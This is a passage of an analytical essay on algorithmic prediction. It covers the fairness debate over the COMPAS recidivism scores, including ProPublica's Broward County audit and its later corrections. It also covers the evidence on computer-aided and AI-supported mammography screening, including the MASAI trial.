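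The evidence behind this favourable first verdict was fairly thin. Northpointe's own 2009 study of 2,328 people reported 68% accuracy, meaning that the score ranked a random pair of people correctly about 68% of the time. New York State began piloting COMPAS in 2001 and extended it to nearly all its probation departments by 2010. It did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation left out race. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the tools' developers. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, asked the federal sentencing commission to study whether such scores were biased. The commission did not do so, and ProPublica carried out its own study instead.

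### The 2016 analysis of Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 matches, they found errors in 3.75%.

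They counted someone as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some minor local offences and arrests for missing court. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these:

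| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who had no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. These false positive rates made the investigation famous. Among people who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated a larger share of white defendants (47.7%) than of Black defendants (28.0%) as low risk.

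ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After it adjusted for prior offences, age, sex and whether the person was later arrested again, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high score.

The article described COMPAS as only "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", citing 61%. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. Overall, 65% of COMPAS's predictions were correct.

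### The company's reply and the academic rejoinder

Northpointe responded in July 2016 with different figures from the same table, which showed that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again. The company called this similarity "predictive parity" and argued that it was the right test, because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. If a given score meant a much higher risk for one race than for another, the judge would have to know the defendant's race to interpret it.

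Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published that September, reached the same conclusion with methods that psychologists use to check exams for bias. They reanalysed 5,278 of the Broward defendants. The score's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white ones. They then tested whether the same score went with the same arrest rate:

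| COMPAS label | New arrest, Black defendants | New arrest, white defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black and white defendants with the same label were arrested at similar rates, and where the rates differ, the rate for Black defendants is higher. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk of arrest, their rate would be lower. Adding race to a model that already included the score did not significantly improve its predictions.

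Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica for treating a borderline result (p = 0.0578, in a sample of more than 10,000) as evidence that the score worked differently by race. That evidence was indeed weak. They objected, too, that the reporters had merged "medium" scores with "high" ones. But raising the cut-off to 8, so that only "high" scores count, does not remove the disparity. By their own figures, the false positive rates fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, though the ratio between them grows.

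Their objection that ProPublica tested the wrong people is even weaker. Northpointe developed the general and violent scores for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. But Broward County gave judges those scores in bail hearings, so ProPublica tested COMPAS as the county used it. The county and the company were responsible for any mismatch.

The rejoinder expressed concern that the article would discredit risk tools in general just as both political parties had come to support reducing imprisonment. It stated that it was not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

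### Why the two sides' measures conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly. Within months, several researchers showed that no tool could have met both sides' standards of fairness, because the two groups were rearrested at different rates.

The conflict follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags sensitivity × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by the (1 − p) × N people who have no new arrest gives:

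false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

With the Broward counts, the terms are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The base rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%, and this difference is the largest contributor to the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 62% for both groups, their false positive rates would still have been 44% and 27%.

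A designer could equalize the false positive rates, but another measure would have to get worse. With the PPV for Black defendants held at 63%, their false positive rate would match that of white defendants only if sensitivity fell from 72% to 38%. COMPAS would then miss 62% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with 48% of the white defendants who did.

If two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a tool with equal positive predictive values for both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal sensitivities. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician then at Carnegie Mellon University, published this argument and applied it to COMPAS.

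Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. If such a score is calibrated, the average score in each group equals the group's base rate p. Suppose that people who go on to have a new arrest have the same average score x in both groups, and that people who do not have the same average score y. Then in each group

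p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y = p·(1 − x + y).

Since x and y are the same for both groups, two different values of p can satisfy the equation only if y = 0 and x = 1. The score would have to be 0 for everyone who won't be arrested again and 1 for everyone who will, which is perfect prediction.

These results apply to any method of prediction, including a judge's. They also explain why *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) found that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

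The theorems show that equal PPVs and unequal base rates lead to unequal error rates. They do not show that the disparity is harmless, that Northpointe won the argument, or who should bear the harm from the errors. They also do not fix the size of the gap. In Broward, COMPAS was considerably more sensitive for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the gap beyond what the base rates alone would have produced.

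### Errors in the audit

ProPublica published its data and code, and the Broward records became perhaps the most widely used data set in research on algorithmic fairness. No one reported a basic mistake in the data until three years later.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. Removing these extra people lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

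| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% | 52% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The finding that made ProPublica's investigation famous still holds. The false positive rates are identical because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. Sensitivity barely changes because the extra people had much the same scores as the other people with new arrests.

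The correction does lower COMPAS's PPVs. In the corrected data, about half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. The mistake had therefore made COMPAS look better, but Northpointe's researchers did not notice it when they used the data to defend the product, and neither did Flores and colleagues. The correction also widens the gap between the two groups' PPVs from about four percentage points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of parity.

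The regression has held up less well. Rudin and colleagues, computer scientists at Duke University, tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. They plotted each defendant's raw score against age and looked at the lowest scores, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These points lay on a curve, whereas Northpointe's guide implied a straight line, with the score falling by a constant amount per year of age. The score dropped by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year until 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

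This matters because age and race are correlated in the Broward data. If a regression handles age badly, a difference due to age can look like an effect of race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that knowing a defendant's race hardly helped to predict the rest of the score. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

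They say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published results use three age bands, with cut-offs at 25 and 45. A milder form of the criticism still applies, because ProPublica's model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, though COMPAS does not. The 45% figure is therefore unreliable, but nobody outside the company can say what the right figure is, because the formula is secret.

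Secrecy also makes incorrect scores hard to spot. Rudin and colleagues listed defendants with long or serious criminal records and the lowest possible score, a combination they thought should be impossible unless someone had entered data incorrectly or left it out. They also describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score.

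The company replied that its guide was an informal description, and that the program counts past arrests, whereas the Duke team had counted charges. Rudin, Wang and Coker responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the "informal description" was an equation. But when they redid part of their analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the score. Their earlier suggestion that COMPAS gives little weight to criminal history may have been partly a result of their data.

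### Accuracy, and compared with whom

The corrected data also suggest that COMPAS adds little accuracy. With a cut-off of 5, its predictions are right for 65.8% of defendants, compared with 63.8% for a rule that predicts no new arrest for anyone. That rule is useless for deciding whom to release, so an accuracy of about 65% is little evidence of the tool's value. The AUROC of about 0.70 is more informative. It means that if we pair a defendant who was rearrested with one who was not, COMPAS ranks them correctly about seven times in ten, which is much better than chance but still wrong for three pairs in ten.

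The practical alternative to COMPAS is a judge's own prediction, not a random guess. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared its predictions with those of people recruited online who had no particular expertise in criminal justice. Participants read short descriptions of Broward defendants' age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. A simple statistical model using only age and the number of prior convictions did as well as either. Many people took the study as proof that COMPAS was worthless.

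In a 2020 reply, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a similar result under the same conditions. But those conditions had helped the participants, who learned after each answer whether they had been right. A judge usually finds out much later, if ever. When Lin's team withheld this feedback, or gave participants longer descriptions, more like the files courts use, algorithms generally did better than people.

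The studies are reasonably consistent with each other. People can match a simple formula if someone gives them the few facts that matter and corrects them constantly, but courtrooms do not provide those conditions. Neither study tested judges, who also see the defendant and hear from lawyers.

The finding about the two-factor model has lasted better than the comparison with amateurs. Rudin and colleagues describe a rule that a computer produced from the Broward data. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using it, but argue that even very complicated models predict reoffending no better than rules of this kind. If so, the case for a secret formula with 137 inputs is weak whatever one thinks about its fairness. Northpointe answers that COMPAS also assesses needs such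 as drug treatment, which such a rule does not.

### Arrest as a proxy for offending

The accuracy and error rates above all use new arrests to measure reoffending. Many crimes are never solved, and police patrol some places more heavily than others. An evaluator who counts arrests can therefore mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour.

Suppose 60% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 85% of the offenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 51% and 39%, the same as in ProPublica's data, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A score calibrated to arrests would exaggerate the first group's risk relative to the second's, and the tests that Flores and colleagues ran could not detect this because they compared the score with arrests.

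This invented example shows only what could have happened in Broward. The relationship between arrests and crimes is hard to measure. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied violent crimes reported to police in 16 states and found in 2021 that racial differences in the chance of arrest varied in size and direction with the kind of crime. So the data are probably distorted, but researchers cannot assume that the distortion always runs in one direction.

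The records also don't show what defendants kept in jail before trial would have done if released, because they had little opportunity to commit a new crime outside. A pretrial score is meant to help judges decide about all defendants, including these.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tests whether COMPAS predicts new arrests better than it predicts outcomes it should not predict. The test recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, then compares each person's prediction error for a new arrest with their error for another outcome, such as being under 25. The test did not show that COMPAS predicts new arrests better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black, though the result for race narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.025, with a p-value of 0.0255. The AUROCs were also similar, at 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being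 under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

Coston stresses that failing this test is inconclusive. The result for age seems weaker than the result for race because far fewer of these defendants were under 25 than had a new arrest, and rarer outcomes produce smaller errors even when the score is worthless. Always predicting 20% for something true of 20% of people gives an average squared error of 0.16, while always predicting 45% for something true of 45% gives 0.25. Recalibration does not remove this advantage. The comparison with race is fairer because about half of the defendants were Black.

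A standard argument against fairness rules, made by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017, is that forcing a tool to have equal error rates reduces public safety, because it releases some high-risk people and detains some low-risk ones. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) replies that this loss of safety is measured with flawed arrest data. If the data exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, a fairness rule that lowers their scores may appear to reduce accuracy when it actually corrects the exaggeration. The paper also contends that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the data.

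The first point is sound, since a biased reference standard cannot establish the cost of fairness, but it cannot establish that the cost is zero either. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Their claim that race causes higher scores also seems to conflict with the Duke team's finding that scores depend only weakly on race, if at all. The two may be compatible if race affects scores mainly through factors such as employment and criminal record, which one analysis counts as part of the effect and the other adjusts for.

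### What judges do with the scores

Risk scores can only change who goes to jail if judges act on them, and judges' accounts of whether they do vary. John Hurley, the judge who ran most of Broward's bail hearings, told Angwin and colleagues that the scores had helped when he was new, but that he had not relied on them for a couple of years. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler rejected a plea deal of a year in county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower, and sent him to prison for two years after seeing his scores. Brennan, who co-created COMPAS, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have imposed without the scores.

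Bo Cowgill of Columbia University tested how much the scores influence judges by comparing Broward defendants just on either side of the boundaries between labels. Defendants just above the line between "low" and "medium" have nearly the same risk as those just below it, so a jump in detention at that line is probably due to the label. Comparing all high scorers with all low scorers would not show this influence, because judges might detain the same people anyway. According to Barenstein, Cowgill found a non-trivial effect, though it is unclear whether the 998 extra people affected it.

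The best-known field evidence comes from Kentucky, which used tools other than COMPAS. A 2011 law there required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the gain faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Even an unbiased tool could therefore contribute to unequal decisions. Both findings count against the early hope that scores would greatly reduce jail populations and the fear that judges would simply follow them.

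In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing, reasoning that the score was only advisory, but required a written warning about its limitations. Rudin and colleagues endorse a legal scholar's objection that judges cannot soundly decide how much weight to give the score if they cannot see how it works.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US non-profit that had promoted risk tools for years as a replacement for cash bail, reversed its position in February 2020. It said the tools could no longer be part of its solution for fair pretrial justice, mainly because the data behind them reflected racial inequality in policing and courts. Academics led by Chelsea Barabas had made a similar argument in 2019.

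Desmarais, whose 2013 review had found so little validation, was among the researchers who publicly defended the tools against that earlier criticism. Rudin and colleagues also defended them, despite their low opinion of COMPAS. They thought the strongest argument was that judges deciding without data are more biased, less consistent and harder to correct than a statistical tool. That seems right as an argument for having some tool rather than none, provided that judges would use it, but the Kentucky results make it doubtful that they would. Neither side in the 2020 debate could point to a jurisdiction where a score had clearly fixed the problem.

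### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Northpointe could publish its formula, which would largely settle whether race affects the scores after accounting for age and criminal history. Better records of unsolved crimes would narrow the dispute over arrests. Another factual question is whether judges are fairer with a score than without one. It is probably the most important of these questions for a county choosing a bail system, but the answer may vary by county.

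More data would not settle whether equal PPVs or equal false positive rates matter more, because people can agree on every number in the Broward tables and still disagree about that. Equal PPVs let a judge interpret a high-risk score the same way for each group. Equal false positive rates matter to defendants who would not have reoffended, since they are the ones harmed by a wrong label.

The choice of cut-off is also a value judgement, and it affects defendants of every race. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 5 wrongly flags 1,282 people and misses 841, about three wrongly flagged for every two missed. In the uncorrected data on Black and white defendants, a cut-off of 8 wrongly flags 272 people and misses 1,687. A judge who treats "medium" as a reason for detention accepts the trade-off at 5, perhaps unknowingly.

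Flores and colleagues would answer that COMPAS reports degrees of risk and does not tell anyone to detain a defendant. That is true, but the company still drew the line between "low" and "medium", and a busy judge may well rely on it. US federal law allows judges to detain a defendant as dangerous before trial only on "clear and convincing evidence". In Broward, a defendant with a medium or high score had roughly a 52% chance of being arrested again within two years, possibly for a misdemeanour. Elected legislators could decide how many people it is acceptable to jail unnecessarily to prevent one new crime of a given kind. If they don't, a private company may end up deciding this through its labels.

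## Mammography software: from computer-aided detection to AI triage

Screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms to find cancers early. In the programmes described below, radiologists found cancer in roughly four to eight of every 1,000 women screened. They also missed some cancers, and since the late 1990s companies have sold software to help them miss fewer.

American clinics adopted the first generation of this software quickly, but large studies then showed that it didn't help. A second generation, built on multilayer neural networks, has done much better, most notably in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. But that trial used the software for a different task than the first generation's, and its most widely reported result is weaker than most reports suggest.

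### Approval and payment in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of California, in June 1998. It was the first commercial system for computer-aided detection (CAD), in which a program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, a radiologist was meant to read the mammogram unaided first, then look at the marks and decide whether any deserved a second look.

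According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, studies showed that the device helped radiologists detect almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. The early studies used collections of mammograms that researchers had chosen because many showed cancer.

A later test of this kind, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows how such a collection can mislead. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screening. CAD raised the share of cancers they identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer they wrongly recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. In this collection, that is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer identified, which many people would accept.

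But a quarter of those women had cancer. If the same two changes occurred in a population where five women in 1,000 have cancer, CAD would find about one extra cancer and cause about 140 extra false alarms for every 2,000 women screened.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. Payments for CAD eventually exceeded $400 million a year.

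### What happened in ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in everyday use. His team collected 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, taken between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to find out who received a diagnosis within a year. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that period, so the team could compare their results before and after:

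| | Before CAD | After CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The increases in false alarms and biopsies were statistically significant, but the increase in sensitivity was not. In situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the duct where they began, made up a larger share of detected cancers after CAD was introduced. Some of them would never become dangerous. Across all 43 facilities, the AUROC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

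The US National Institutes of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the team's estimate that CAD caused 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed. This estimate may be too favorable to CAD because it assumes that the uncertain gain in sensitivity was real. An accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

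This evidence came from film mammograms read by radiologists who were new to the software, and only 156 women at the seven facilities had cancer after CAD arrived. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues addressed most of these possible objections by comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. The false positive rates were 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

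Lehman's team did not confirm the earlier study's finding that CAD causes many extra false alarms, but they also found no clear benefit from CAD. More worryingly, among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The team advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup analysis of an observational study. The Hospitalist published an adapted version of the commentary that accompanied the study as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

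Computer-aided detection software could make radiologists worse at finding cancers because its marks were so rarely correct. NIH explained that a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. A radiologist who recalled a woman for even one in 100 false marks would cause 20 false alarms per marked cancer, and might have found that cancer without the software. The only practical response was to dismiss nearly every mark, and after months of doing so, a radiologist could easily dismiss a correct one too.

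CAD can also do harm when it fails to mark a lesion. In a reading test published in 2006, Stephen Taplin and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. The FDA had approved CAD on the assumption that radiologists would finish their own reading first, but nothing stopped a busy radiologist from relying on the software to find suspicious areas.

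### The second generation and its first critics

Older CAD programs relied largely on features that engineers chose, such as the bright specks of calcium that often accompany in situ cancer. From about 2015, researchers instead trained neural networks on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes.

The best-known early result came from Google. In January 2020 Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed radiologists on past mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. Its false positive rate was lower than the original radiologists' by 1.2 percentage points in the British data and 5.7 in the American data. The share of cancers it missed was lower by 2.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. Many news reports presented this as AI beating doctors, although no doctor had used the system to treat a patient.

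Benjamin Haibe-Kains of the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto and more than 20 colleagues objected in the same journal that October. Google had not released its code or trained model, and had described its methods too briefly for anyone to rebuild the system. The critics argued that this undermined the study's scientific value, because other researchers could not check the result or test the system on their own patients, but they gave no evidence that the result was wrong. The Google team then published more technical detail but not the model, arguing that unrestricted access to such a tool could put patients at risk.

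A 2021 review in the *BMJ* by Karoline Freeman and colleagues was more damaging to the field as a whole. In the three large studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Five smaller studies found AI more accurate than a radiologist, but they were laboratory tests on selected mammograms, the kind of evidence that had misled people about CAD.

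The figure of 34 out of 36 is weak evidence about the best commercial products, because most of the 36 systems were entries in one public competition. Studies of old records can also underestimate AI's accuracy. Women whom radiologists cleared at the time had no biopsy, so if the software flags one of them, the researchers count a false positive unless a cancer appeared during follow-up. Freeman's team was still right that nobody had shown AI could safely replace a radiologist, and in its review it called for studies in real screening programmes.

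### How the MASAI trial worked

Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues had already begun the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which enrolled women at four sites in the southwest of the country between April 2021 and December 2022. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes twice as much of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

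*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and reports on the first 80,033 women. After each X-ray, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

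The researchers had evidently learned from CAD. Transpara can also mark suspicious spots, but the researchers switched the marks off for examinations scoring below 8, about 70% of the total. Radiologists first read each mammogram without marks. They always saw the risk score, because the researchers wanted it to make them more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and more relaxed about low-risk ones. The researchers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but a radiologist always made the decision.

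| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that the AI group's radiologists found, which supports sending those examinations to a second reader. The result cannot show that the low scores were safe, because the table includes only cancers that someone noticed. A low score might have made a radiologist less likely to notice a cancer, and the researchers had to wait to find the ones that were missed.

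The AI group required 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. Lång and colleagues did not measure time, but at 50 examinations an hour the difference is about 740 hours of a radiologist's work. In the full trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the standard group. The false positive rate was about 1.5% in both.

### Non-inferior, or 12% better?

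The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening, either before the next one or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

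MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Such a trial makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, here a large saving in radiologists' time. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was just under that limit.

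The trial would have shown that AI was better only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would typically make counts of this size differ by about 13, which is more than the observed difference of 11. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

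Many reports nevertheless treated the 12% reduction as established. ScreenPoint Medical, the software's maker, announced a "12% reduction" in *MASAI RCT* (2026), and a medical news site ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) referred to "significant decreases", though the decreases were not statistically significant. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reported a 12% reduction but also quoted Jessie Gommers, the lead author, and colleagues as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". HealthDay (2026) correctly reported a non-inferior rate.

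The mistake is easy to make because 0.88 is 12% below 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" and gave both counts, which accurately describes the women in the trial. A headline that AI "cuts" such cancers is a claim about what the software causes. "Non-inferior" is an unappealing term for a press release, and it slightly understates the result. A modest reduction is the most likely single explanation of the data, but the evidence for it is weak. There is good evidence that Swedish radiologists can do 44% less reading without missing many more cancers.

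### Overdiagnosis and deaths

One comparison of missed cancers in MASAI did reach statistical significance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), which seems to contradict the uncertain result for interval cancers. The counts explain why:

| | AI group | Standard group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
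| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the remaining gap of 65. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years.

That could be very good news, because a tumour found two or three years early is often easier to treat. But some of these tumours might never have caused symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a healthy woman to surgery or radiotherapy for no benefit. The trial's measure of sensitivity counts both kinds of tumour, so it would have risen even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

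Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and Lund University describes them as mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. But among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. Lång and colleagues acknowledged that this could mean overdiagnosis and that the software might still be too sensitive to calcium specks, as CAD had been. They also noted that a more sensitive test finds unusually many cancers the first time a programme uses it, so later screening rounds should be more informative.

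Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Lång told Live Science, in *"A second set of eyes"*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of breast cancer mortality. It is a reasonable proxy, but AI support did not clearly change it in MASAI. The same article calls the trial the first time AI has been shown to improve outcomes for breast cancer patients, which overstates the result because the trial did not measure survival. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, gives reason for caution because it also finds more cancers than standard mammograms do, but when Lång's team wrote in 2023, no one had convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

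### Other results from 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The other large studies are informative but more prone to bias.

The German PRAIM study, published in January 2025, followed 463,094 women in the national screening programme. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the researchers had to correct statistically for differences between the two groups. In Scotland, an evaluation of a program called Mia in 10,889 women found that AI could increase cancer detection by 10.4% and cut workload by more than 30% (University of Glasgow, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, 2026).

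Google reported two more studies, both British, in March 2026. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes the first, in which a Google system analysed past mammograms from 115,973 women. Working alone, the system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that both original readers had missed. The headline *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* was based on these results.

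The second study tested the software when people could overrule it. It used records from about 46,000 women and replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration under local rules. The combination was non-inferior to two human readers and would have reduced readings by an estimated 46%, but it did not repeat the superior detection found in the first study. In 93 cases, the pairs rejected the AI's correct recommendation to recall a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers were hard to see and had originally been found only between screenings or at the next one.

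This resembles the old problem with CAD, since a correct warning is useless if the radiologist doesn't believe it. Google's researchers suggest building trust and explaining the AI's output better. That may help, but more trust would also lead radiologists to act on more false alarms unless they can tell which warnings to believe.

The first study also included a live test at 12 London sites, where the system processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. It recalled more women than the human readers did, even after the researchers adjusted its threshold, according to O'Hare, who reported on the work for Imperial College London. Xi and Golden attribute the need for recalibration to a distribution shift between historical and current mammograms. A hospital that installed the system with its original settings would have had more false alarms than expected from the published tests. A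 larger British trial, EDITH, is planned to compare several AI products in use at 30 sites.

### Whether MASAI vindicates the old software

MASAI tested a new program in a new role, so it can't reverse the verdict on the ImageChecker. American clinics paid extra to add CAD to the work of a single radiologist, whereas in Sweden AI replaced most of the second readings. If a radiologist with software does exactly as well as the usual arrangement, the software has failed in an American clinic, which bought it to get better results, but succeeded in Sweden, where it frees a second radiologist for other work.

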